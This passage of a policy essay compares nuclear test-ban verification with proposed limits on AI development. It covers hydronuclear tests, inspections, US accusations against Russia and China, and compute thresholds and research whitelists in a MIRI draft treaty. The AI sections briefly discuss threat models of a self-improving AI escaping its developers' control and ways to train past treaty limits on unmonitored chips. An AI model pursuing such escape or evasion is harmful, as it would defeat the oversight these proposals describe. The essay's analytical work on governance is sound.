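A hydronuclear test is small enough to escape detection by the network even without a cavity to muffle it. The lowest detection threshold in the table above is 5 tons, nearly 2,800 times the 1.8 kg yield that American officials once wanted the treaty to allow. It is also 50 times the 100 kg that Russia's nuclear ministry has traditionally set as the upper limit for a hydronuclear test.

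In a hydronuclear test, as in a subcritical experiment, the chemical explosive may release more energy than the fission. If a test used 20 kg of explosive and the fission released energy equivalent to another 1 kg, even a seismometer in the next tunnel would record an explosion only about 5% larger than the chemical one alone. A strong steel vessel can hold in the radioactive gas. The National Research Council calls hydronuclear tests "essentially impossible to detect by any known remote techniques", though a spy or an intercepted message might still reveal one.

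Both superpowers used to treat hydronuclear experiments as something other than nuclear tests in the usual sense. The United States conducted 46 during the 1958–61 testing moratorium to fix safety problems in warheads already in production, after President Eisenhower decided that they did not count as weapon tests. The largest released less energy than 5 grams of TNT. The Soviet Union carried out about 90 hydronuclear experiments up to 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, classed experiments that released the equivalent of less than a ton of TNT as laboratory work and left them out of his catalogue of Soviet nuclear tests.

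### Sending inspectors

When the treaty is in force, any member will be able to request an on-site inspection based on the network's data, its own intelligence or both. At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council must approve. Inspectors may then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 days. The inspected state can restrict access to some areas, but each may cover no more than 4 square kilometres and all of them together no more than 50.

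The inspectors search a wide area first, then narrow it. They can fly over the area to look for craters and disturbed ground, set out seismometers to record aftershocks, and use magnetic and electrical surveys to find buried pipes and boreholes. They also sample gas from the soil for xenon and argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the rock and has a half-life of 35 days. They would probably still find some of these gases 150 days after a 1-kiloton test. With the Council's permission, they can drill for samples. A host that closed off the test location would not necessarily hide the test, since inspectors could work within about a kilometre of the site and might infer where to look from which areas were closed.

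The National Research Council judged that inspectors who could work freely in roughly the right place would probably find evidence of a test with a yield above about 100 tons, but would probably find nothing if the test were much smaller. Inspection therefore helps investigate a tremor that suggests a test of several hundred tons, but it does not help detect hydronuclear tests, whose yields are much smaller.

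On-site inspections are not available yet, because the right to inspect comes from the treaty and the Executive Council that must approve a request will exist only after the treaty enters into force. Sceptics also doubt that a divided Council would produce the 30 votes needed for approval. The National Research Council thought that by the time the United States had enough evidence to win the vote, it would probably already know whether a test had taken place. An inspection could still convince other governments, or give an innocent state a way to clear its name.

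The organisation practises with full-scale field exercises. It held the first two in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and scheduled a third in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). About 250 experts took part, with around 150 tonnes of equipment. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that they had to search some 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region for planted sites. That is close to the largest area the treaty allows.

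Floyd describes the exercise in a 2026 interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. The participants came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. One group acted as inspectors, another as the inspected state, and others as the governments that had asked for the inspection. The organisers used no nuclear material. An exercise like this can show whether the equipment works and whether the inspectors can do their job in a desert, but not how a government with something to hide would treat them.

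### Watching the permitted experiments

Detecting the smallest tests requires instruments beside the experiment, and no treaty requires a state to allow such instruments. In June 2023, NNSA head Jill Hruby said the United States was willing to work with others on reciprocal visits. According to the Hoover Institution, each country would take radiation detectors to the others' subcritical experiments to confirm that they complied with the treaty. CBRNE Central, a trade site, reported that Hruby also stressed openness about the chemical explosions in Nevada. The American weapons laboratories have studied methods for such checks at the underground laboratory there. But in February 2026, Rusten was still urging the five nuclear powers to start talks on standard neutron-detection equipment.

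A rough calculation shows why neutron counts would help. A 4 kg piece of weapons plutonium undergoes about 100,000 spontaneous fissions a second, or about one during the ten microseconds (millionths of a second) when an implosion might compress it most. At *k* = 0.99, that one fission would lead to about 100 in all. A supercritical test that released as much energy as a gram of TNT would involve about 130 trillion fissions. Total energy cannot define the legal limit, but a test big enough to teach a weapons designer much would normally stand out. If the host fired extra neutrons into the plutonium, as the United States plans to do with ZEUS, visitors would also need to know how many.

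Visitors could make a second check after the shot. Fission leaves radioactive fragments that give off gamma rays of known energies, so visitors could use a detector outside the sealed vessel to estimate how many fissions took place. A secretive host might prefer this to a neutron detector that recorded the whole experiment, because the total reveals less about how the plutonium behaved from moment to moment.

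The National Research Council was less hopeful, warning that even persistent monitoring close to a test site might fail to distinguish hydronuclear tests from subcritical ones. This is a good reason to doubt seismometers and air samplers in the surrounding hills, but less so detectors a few metres from the plutonium. A more serious limitation is that visitors can check only the experiments they see, so a state could invite them to a lawful experiment and later carry out a forbidden one without them.

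Governments could begin with more modest measures. American officials have invited foreign officials and civilian experts to visit the Nevada facilities, and scientists from all five nuclear powers have discussed the basic science of plutonium at conferences. The National Research Council suggested that states also explain how they make sure their experiments stay subcritical. Visits and explanations cannot prove that a past experiment was lawful, but they would give outsiders a better idea of what normal activity looks like.

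### What a cheat would gain

The National Research Council's committee compared the chance of hiding a test with what the tester would learn from it. Its estimates, summarised below, update the Academies' 2002 list.

| Yield | Chance of hiding the test | What a state with long testing experience could gain | What a less experienced state could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ton | Good | Safety checks; tests of some simple fission designs and computer codes | Practice in weapons physics |
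| 1–100 tons | Depends heavily on the place | New low-yield weapons | Safety checks; modest improvements to simple designs |
| 100 tons–1 kiloton | Poor without decoupling, better with it | Proof that compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton work | Better implosion designs |
| 1–10 kilotons | Poor even with decoupling | Low-yield boosted and thermonuclear weapons | The same, eventually |
| Over 10 kilotons | None | New types of boosted and thermonuclear weapon | The same, eventually |

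The tests that would help a country most are also the hardest to hide. The committee could not identify "any significant advantage" from secret tests with yields below a ton, although it thought they might help Russia maintain or modernise its arsenal because Russia has long experience of hydronuclear tests. It was unsure how China could use such tests. Russia might also develop new battlefield weapons with hidden low-yield tests, but it could probably build such weapons from old designs without testing. The committee found no gain from hidden tests that would force the United States to resume testing in response.

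Verification can reasonably be judged by whether monitors would catch the violations that matter militarily. By that standard, the shared network and national intelligence work well against the multi-kiloton tests needed for new strategic weapons, but less well against a single decoupled test of a few hundred tons. One such test could be enough for a nuclear power to confirm a repair, or for a new one to find out whether its first bomb works, and either might risk detection once.

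Critics object to the "militarily relevant" standard because the treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including those that nobody can detect. *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, contrasts the organisation's confidence that it can catch any "militarily relevant" test with the National Research Council's figure of "a few kilotons worldwide". The paper presents that figure as the network's detection limit, but in the Council's study it is the yield below which a test might be hidden by decoupling or among mining blasts. The limit for an ordinary underground test is several times lower. The critics are still right that "militarily relevant" leaves out the smallest violations, and the study did not persuade some defence experts. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, by Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012),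 continued to question the case for ratification. Paul Robinson, a former Sandia director, had told the Senate in 1999 that he would prefer a limit monitors could check.

The committee could judge which violations mattered because the United States had decades of test results showing what designers learn at each yield. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so a government could not estimate as confidently how much a rival would gain from a secret training run of a given size.

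Even a militarily worthless test can damage the ban, because a government that believes its rivals are conducting hydronuclear tests may want to do the same. Rivals that are not conducting them have no agreed way to prove it.

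## The accusations against Russia and China

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the test ban, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its nuclear test site. Crews were working at the site, and the CIA at first took the tremor for a nuclear test. But seismologists placed it under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the site, and a smaller tremor followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. By November the CIA had accepted that the event was not nuclear. Experts recalled the mistake in 2026, when the United States accused China of a secret test, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute.

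The 1997 claim collapsed because it concerned one tremor, which anybody with seismic data could locate. Later public accusations against Russia have not named a particular tremor, so outsiders have had nothing to check.

### Russia

Suspicion of Novaya Zemlya continued after the mistake. Kimball recounts that in 2002 officials told Congress of intelligence that Russia was preparing to test again. In 2009 the Republican members of the strategic posture commission used older intelligence assessments to argue that Russia was breaking the ban. But the Obama administration's under secretary of state for arms control, Rose Gottemoeller, told Congress in 2015 that only North Korea had tested weapons with a nuclear yield this century.

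On 29 May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said in a speech that Russia "probably is not adhering to its nuclear testing moratorium" in line with the zero-yield standard. A reporter asked whether Russia was conducting forbidden tests or had only equipped its site for them. Ashley would say only that Russia had the "capability", which was a much weaker claim. A site equipped for subcritical experiments can usually carry out a very small supercritical test too, by compressing more plutonium or compressing it harder, so the United States has the same capability. The Moscow Times reported that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the test-ban organisation, thought the press had probably overstated Ashley's remarks.

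Two weeks later, on 13 June, the agency issued a statement that removed the earlier doubt but gave no new evidence or level of confidence. Kimball thought it unclear whether the other intelligence agencies had jointly reached the same conclusion. The State Department then took up the charge in its annual compliance reports, which assess whether countries are keeping their arms control commitments.

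| Date | Who spoke | Position on Russian testing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Gottemoeller | Only North Korea has tested with a nuclear yield this century |
| April 2019 | State Department | No charge against Russia |
| 29 May 2019 | Ashley | Russia is "probably" not adhering; it has the "capability" |
| 13 June 2019 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Russia has conducted tests that "created nuclear yield" |
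| August 2019 | State Department | Russia has not adhered to its moratorium |
| 2021 | State Department, under President Biden | Russian activities are still inconsistent with zero yield |
| April 2025 | State Department | Russia has conducted supercritical tests |

In 2019 Kimball suspected that officials hostile to the treaty had reinterpreted old intelligence. That explanation became harder to sustain when the Biden administration kept the charge in its first report, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* describes. But the government still did not publish evidence that outsiders could assess. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* had already criticised the 2020 edition for this omission. Another official repeated the accusation in Geneva in February 2026 without elaborating.

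Russia has denied the accusations. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the 2019 accusation "a crude provocation", and his deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia was acting in full accordance with the treaty and its own moratorium. Vladimir Shamanov, who chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, argued that "Nuclear tests cannot be carried out secretly." This is untrue of hydronuclear tests, which a steel vessel can hide from any distant instrument. For the same reason, Zerbo's assurance that his network had detected no Russian tests did little to clear Russia.

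Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who knows the Russian laboratories well, doubted that Russia was using small tests to create new weapons. He told the New York Times that any such tests were more likely meant to check the safety and reliability of old weapons, and that he did not think they were "militarily significant". His view helps in judging how much a violation would matter, but not whether one took place.

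### China

The case against China began in August 2019, when the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before. The department did not conclude that China had broken the ban, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). The phrase "or experiments" could cover lawful subcritical work. The department's 2020 report expressed concern about explosive containment chambers and extensive digging at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. The United States uses steel vessels and tunnels for its own subcritical experiments, so neither observation shows a violation.

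On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made the first direct accusation. He told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, muffled it by decoupling, and prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". According to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, the State Department had not mentioned such a test in its April 2025 report, and it was unclear when officials had concluded that one had taken place.

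This time the government offered data. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 from Lop Nur, some 720 km away. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026), an NPR report, quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Newsday reported that six days later, in Geneva, he called it a "probable explosion". He based this on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said the signal suggested a single blast rather than the series typical of mining.

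Yeaw put the yield at 10 tons and said that about 5 tonnes of conventional explosive would have produced the same signal. The National Research Council's formula for hard rock gives about 20 tons for the same magnitude, which is reasonably close for such an estimate. But AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026) reports that Yeaw's figure assumes the explosion was in close contact with hard rock below the water table. DiNanno, however, had said that China used decoupling. If a cavity in hard rock weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been 200 to 400 tons. That would fit the claim about planned yields in the hundreds of tons, but the seismic data cannot show that there was a cavity.

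Seismologists outside the US government found the event but could not identify it. The test-ban organisation recorded two tiny events twelve seconds apart but could not explain them. Yeaw described only one explosion, which would leave the other event unexplained. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a signal at the right time from the region of Lop Nur. The signal's P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in data from only one good station, and that it could not fix the location precisely. It would neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

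The location is important because tremors of this size are common. If their number rises tenfold with each one-point drop in magnitude, nearly 400 a day reach magnitude 2.75 worldwide. A method that misclassified one natural tremor in a thousand as an explosion would produce more than 100 false alarms a year. Very few of those would come from a nuclear test site, so a precise location at Lop Nur would make the American claim much stronger.

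Comparing the tremor with earlier tests at Lop Nur is also difficult. The 1990–96 tests had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), a Californian group that works on earthquake and tsunami risk. Even the smallest produced waves about 140 times larger than those of a magnitude 2.75 event, and the waves from small explosions are not exact scaled-down versions of those from large ones. Still, known waveforms can help analysts find signals too weak to see above the noise. Two experts at Lawrence Livermore, cited by Liang, estimated in 2020 that this technique might reveal new explosions of a few tons or less at old test sites. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applies a version of it to recordings from the day of the alleged test. He starts from three possibilities: the event was too small for the monitoring network, the network's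 analysts missed it, or there was no event. The signal NORSAR found makes it unlikely that there was no event.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that the test-ban organisation had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026). This was a fair account of the organisation's first statement, but it did not rule out a test. A few days later the organisation explained that both events were far too small for its network to identify.

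Satellite pictures show new construction at Lop Nur, including at least one tunnel, but a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence for or against the claim. The study added that a test could have taken place outside the area it examined, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026).

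An inspection now would be less useful than one made soon after the event. Argon-37, one of the gases inspectors look for, had gone through almost 59 half-lives by the time the United States made its accusation, so none would remain. Inspectors could still find longer-lived fission products if they drilled in exactly the right place, but they would need to know where that was and have China's permission.

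### Cheating, disagreement or mistake

Russia and China may accept the zero-yield standard and secretly break it, or they may read the treaty more loosely than the United States does. Or American analysts may have mistaken lawful work, or an earthquake, for a forbidden test.

DiNanno argued that China cheated deliberately. According to ExchangeMonitor (2026), he said that China hid its explosions because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". The United States has yet to prove its case, including the claim that China built a cavity to muffle a test. If China did build one, DiNanno's argument is good, since a government that thought its test lawful would have less reason to disguise it. Yeaw added that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own test site in Nevada. The refusal is suspicious, but governments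 also hide lawful weapons work.

China would have a plausible motive for testing. It has much less test data than its rivals, and PISM thinks China may want warheads of 1 to 10 kilotons for new regional missiles. Tests of a few hundred tons could help it improve designs for small weapons. Russia has a far longer testing record and would have less to gain from the tiny experiments the United States accuses it of conducting.

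A different reading of the rule fits Russia better. Its former atomic energy minister, Mikhailov, did not count experiments below a ton as nuclear tests, and Ryabkov could deny violating the treaty without saying whether he thought it banned them. American officials have disagreed on this point. In 2019 Ashley said that Russia had not affirmed the zero-yield standard, which would suggest a disagreement over what the treaty bans. At the same event Tim Morrison, a White House official, said that Russia's actions ran "counter or contrary to its own statements" about the treaty, which would mean that Russia was breaking a rule it had accepted. The Russian statements that Kimball has collected support Morrison's implication that Russia had accepted the rule, but they are not evidence that Russia broke it.

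Even a looser reading of the test ban could hardly excuse the test that China allegedly conducted. A yield of ten tons is 100 times the traditional Russian limit for a hydronuclear test, and the actual yield would be far higher if the explosion was decoupled.

The remaining possibility is that American analysts made a mistake. PISM suggests that they might have misread a large conventional explosion or a subcritical experiment at Lop Nur. A subcritical experiment seems unlikely, because one that used 20 kg of explosive would release only 1/250 of the energy of the 5 tonnes that Yeaw gave as the conventional equivalent. A large conventional explosion would fit the data much better, and an earthquake might too. Yeaw observed that the signal did not resemble mining, but that does not rule out a single conventional blast of the kind the United States sets off in Nevada for research.

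Analysts could more easily confuse subcritical and hydronuclear experiments in Russia's case. To prove that *k* had exceeded 1, American intelligence would probably need an informant, intercepted messages or Russian measurements, which it may have. PISM infers high confidence because members of Congress have not disputed assessments made under Biden. But analysts can be confident and wrong, and most members of Congress cannot reinterpret the raw intelligence.

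For China, the public evidence supports only the conclusion that a small seismic event occurred in the Lop Nur region on 22 June 2020 and that its waves had some features of an explosion. Seismic waves cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. For Russia, the American government has published its conclusion but not the evidence behind it. Neither accusation is absurd, and the United States may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing its sources.

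The right response to the accusations depends on why they arose. If a state is cheating, inspections could help catch it, provided its tests are large enough to leave traces. If lawful work has been mistaken for cheating, instruments beside permitted experiments could clear up the mistake. If governments disagree about what the treaty means, they could state explicitly whether hydronuclear tests are legal. A new American test would not settle any of these questions, and if the accusations were mistaken, it would make the United States the first of the three countries to break the rule.

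### Testing "on an equal basis"

President Trump's order of October 2025 to test "on an equal basis" treated the accusations as established fact. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then played down the order, saying that the government was planning "noncritical explosions" to test the other parts of a weapon, according to *Trump* (2025), from the trade news service ExchangeMonitor. If he meant subcritical experiments, as ExchangeMonitor assumed, the order changed little, since the United States had been conducting those for decades. But Trump told *60 Minutes* that Russia and China were testing in secret and that he did not want America to be "the only country that doesn't test".

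In February 2026 Yeaw moved closer to the president's version. He said the United States would not go back to huge explosions in the atmosphere, but he explained "equal basis" by saying "Look no further than China or Russia for that standard." He left the timing to Trump. That standard would allow the United States to do what it accuses the other two countries of doing, and the alleged tests differ greatly in size. Matching Russia might mean a hydronuclear test with a yield of a few grams or kilograms, while matching China might mean a test with a yield of hundreds of tons.

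Planning has gone further than the public statements. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) cites an internal NNSA document from February that commits the agency to carrying out the president's testing directive before the end of 2028. The document does not make clear what kind of test that would be.

Interest in testing also predates the public case against China. In 2020 officials in the first Trump administration debated conducting an explosive test to gain leverage over Russia and China in arms control talks, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). In March 2019, two months before Ashley's speech, four Republican senators, including Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, asked Trump whether he would consider withdrawing America's signature from the treaty. Some of those making the accusations therefore already wanted to be free of the treaty, which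 is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't show that the intelligence is wrong.

The State Department has a serious argument for acting on suspicion. If one nuclear power keeps a strict rule while another quietly keeps a looser one, the second might gain a growing advantage. A government that waits for proof may wait forever, because it cannot expect to detect the smallest tests. But the same reasoning works against a rival that has done nothing wrong. Russia cannot prove that no experiment at Novaya Zemlya has ever become supercritical, and China cannot prove that a tremor six years ago was natural. Both governments would deny the accusations whether or not they were true, so their denials give Washington no evidence either way.

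Suspicion could therefore end the moratorium even if nobody had cheated. The United States might conduct a hydronuclear test to match what it believed Russia was doing. Russia has promised to respond in kind, and in November 2025 President Putin asked officials for proposals on possible first steps towards preparing tests, although his spokesman said preparations had not begun. In February 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, warned of a "domino effect". Each government would describe its own test as a reaction. If the American test was small and secret, Russia might also have to rely on suspicion, and could use the American argument to justify doing so.

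States can abandon the rule more easily because the treaty is not in force and the moratoria are only national promises. Signatories still have a legal duty not to undermine the treaty, and in 2016 the five nuclear powers jointly accepted that a test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). A state could try to escape this duty by withdrawing its signature, but it would then lose access to the monitoring network's data and its vote in the organisation. Even an American government that dislikes the treaty therefore has a reason to remain a signatory.

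Russia's mission in Vienna argues that monitoring data alone cannot prove a violation. According to TASS's *Claims of Russian, Chinese nuclear trials not supported by facts* (2026), the mission said in March 2026 that until inspections are possible, any claim a political leader bases on such data is only a suggestion. This is a reasonable warning against hasty accusations, but as a rule of evidence it would protect a guilty state as well as an innocent one. Russia also made inspections less likely when it revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty, and the United States and China have kept inspectors away by never ratifying it.

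Governments have settled a dispute like this before. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts how arguments over whether the Soviet Union was cheating held up American ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in the 1980s. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other country's test site. The measurements helped to show that rock at the two sites carried seismic waves differently, which had made some lawful Soviet tests look too large. New protocols to the treaty followed. That dispute was easier to settle than the current one because both countries were openly testing and could arrange an explosion to measure.

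Access to Chinese sites also has a precedent. After the United States and China began scientific exchanges in the late 1970s, the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia arranged for staff from an American weapons laboratory to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). They brought back information about the geology and depth of the testing tunnels. In 2002 a Russian presidential adviser, Igor Sergeev, suggested extra sensors and exchanges of geological data at test sites, though Russia expected these to follow American ratification.

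The Trump administration had been holding quiet talks with Beijing that touched on China's compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October 2026 the two governments were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that American officials were pressing for the visits, though a source told CNN that China had first raised the idea. The discussions covered American national laboratories and equivalent Chinese facilities, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). A laboratory tour would not reveal what happened in a tunnel at Lop Nur in 2020, but it could make later visits to test sites easier to arrange.

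In an interview Kommersant published in mid-November, Russia's representative in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, but that the nuclear powers could still prevent one if they kept strictly to their moratoria. By early December 2026 none of the three governments had announced a nuclear explosion, and the United States had not withdrawn its accusations or the order to test.

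## Where a comparable line for AI could be drawn

The United States, Russia and China disagree about what happened in one another's test tunnels, but their physicists all know what it means for *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, to exceed 1. An AI agreement would need a line that rivals understood in the same way, that somebody could measure, and that lay close to the danger. The test ban falls short on the third requirement, because the smallest tests it forbids are nearly useless to a weapons designer.

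The MIRI draft treaty shows why a line is harder to draw for AI than for nuclear tests. The treaty targets superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition. Under the draft, governments would therefore presume that anyone who breaks its limits on AI development without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so it matters a great deal where those limits are set. They could apply to the computation used in training, the training techniques, the abilities of the finished model, or the use of AI to improve AI.

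### Counting operations

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its outputs. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the training compute. The draft sets a stricter limit on further training of an existing model than on training a new one.

| Training compute | New model | Further training of an existing model |
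|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | Advance approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | Ban |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Ban |

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that threshold by the middle of 2025. Anyone can download many of these models, and no treaty could withdraw the ones already released this way. The limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

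The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would own more. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half their top speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. At that rate, their owner could secretly reach the monitored range, which starts at 10²² FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where training a new model becomes forbidden.

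The limit on further training has a weakness. By the same arithmetic, sixteen chips reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so someone could take a powerful public model and train it past the treaty's limit in under eleven weeks, on machines that no inspector was monitoring.

Training compute is still the easiest of the possible lines to define and measure. A developer can count the operations, and an outsider who knows how many chips a site has can work out the maximum number of operations those chips could have performed in a given time. Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent for a cap of this kind.

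The connection with danger is much looser, and better algorithms weaken it every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and others (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, the hundredfold gap between the draft's monitoring threshold and its ban would close in *t* years, where

3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2

After one year, 16 H100s could train a model that matches today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in eight months instead of two years. After two years they would need 81 days, and after 4.2 years a week. By then, a training run that currently needs no approval would produce a model as capable as the largest the treaty currently allows.

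Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold. That equals about 1.8 years of progress at the average rate, or more than 40% of the time it would take to close the gap. Under the draft treaty, a technical body would test the capabilities of models trained in the monitored range and could propose lower thresholds in response. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. Nuclear inspectors do not need a similar process, because the physics of plutonium does not change.

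A training limit also does not cover what developers do with a model after training. They can let it reason for longer or find better ways to prompt it, without changing its weights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such improvements could weaken their scheme.

### A list of approved techniques

The draft deals with better algorithms mainly by restricting them. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. The list would cover a model's architecture, the algorithms that adjust its weights, how developers choose or generate its data, and how they split the work among chips. Developers would have to hand over all their code and data before starting a run, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

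The draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods of training on scattered chips outside monitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted activity as either "controlled" (permitted under monitoring) or "prohibited". Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for a specific task, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

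A whitelist is fairly clear to an inspector who has the code, though someone would have to decide how large a change makes a technique new. The draft allows the technical body to approve small modifications in advance. The boundary around research is much vaguer. A better way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general one, and its inventor might not know until somebody tried it. The draft would set up an office to answer such questions, which suggests that many are expected.

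Research would also be much harder for outsiders to observe than training. A large training run needs thousands of chips, but a new idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Developers usually try a new method on small models first, and they could do this below 10²² FLOP, where nobody checks the code. Inspectors might not see the method until somebody used it in a larger run, and they might never see it if that run was secret.

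Old techniques can still be dangerous, because with enough chips, developers could use approved methods to train a far more powerful model than any that exists. The whitelist is useful mainly because it slows the improvements in training methods that would otherwise make the compute limit obsolete.

A whitelist for AI research would reverse the test ban's approach. A weapons scientist with a new kind of experiment needs to show only that it isn't a nuclear explosion, whereas an AI researcher with a new method would need permission to use it at any substantial scale, whatever the purpose.

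### What the finished model can do

A limit on an AI's abilities would track the danger much more closely than a limit on the computation used to train it. A government worried about engineered viruses, for example, cares whether an AI can help make one. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, has an appendix of "critical capabilities". According to MIRI, these include highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

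Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a capability limit too, but they rejected it because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. According to MIRI, developers cannot even predict how good their next model will be at a narrow task such as finding flaws in software. Abilities also tend to develop together, so a company that trains a model to be a better programmer will probably make it better at AI research as well, even if it did not intend to.

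The builders of the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, could calculate when their pile of uranium and graphite bricks would sustain a chain reaction. AI developers have no theory that would let them stop just before a comparable threshold. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts that Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach this point between the 56th and 57th layers. As the workers added the 57th, they put in rods that absorbed neutrons, then pulled one out a little at a time. Fermi correctly predicted which pull would make the reaction self-sustaining.

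Regulators could instead test a model during training. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could ask for copies of a partly trained model and pause the run if it found worrying abilities. This would catch some problems early, but a model can improve a great deal afterwards through further training or scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long task. A test therefore shows only what the model did with the methods its testers knew about, and someone may find a better method a year later, when the model is already in wide use.

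Agreeing on a score would also be difficult. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an example from chess. Programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. The choice of scale matters much more for measuring how fast AI is improving itself than for enforcing a legal limit. To enforce a limit, inspectors need only decide whether a model is above or below it, and any scale that ranks models in the right order will do.

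### When AI does the research

MAIM's clearest red line is intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks, quoted by MIRI, describes as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He expects a recursion to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and sabotage it.

A rival a few months behind could normally hope to catch up, but if the leader's AI began to improve itself quickly, those months might become an enormous difference in ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the leader might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its rivals too.

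The word "fully" matters because human speed limits the pace of research as long as people must do any of the work. If AI does 90% of the work in almost no time, but people must do the other 10% at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times as fast as before. The maximum is twenty times if AI does 95%, and a hundred times if it does 99%.

The arithmetic also shows why full automation makes a poor legal line. A laboratory could go a hundred times faster without crossing it, and could avoid crossing it by having one person approve each experiment. MIRI calls this problem "salami slicing" because each step towards automation is small, so a rival never has a good moment to declare that the other side has gone too far. MIRI also thinks the line comes too late, since a company that already uses AI to write its software would need to change little to start a recursion. MIRI would rather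 deter earlier and more visible steps, such as gathering many chips in one place, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Another difficulty is that full automation describes who does the research, not how much the research achieves. AI might do all the work even as each discovery became harder than the last. To know whether improvement would sustain itself, governments would need a measure like *k*.

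### How many gains follow from one

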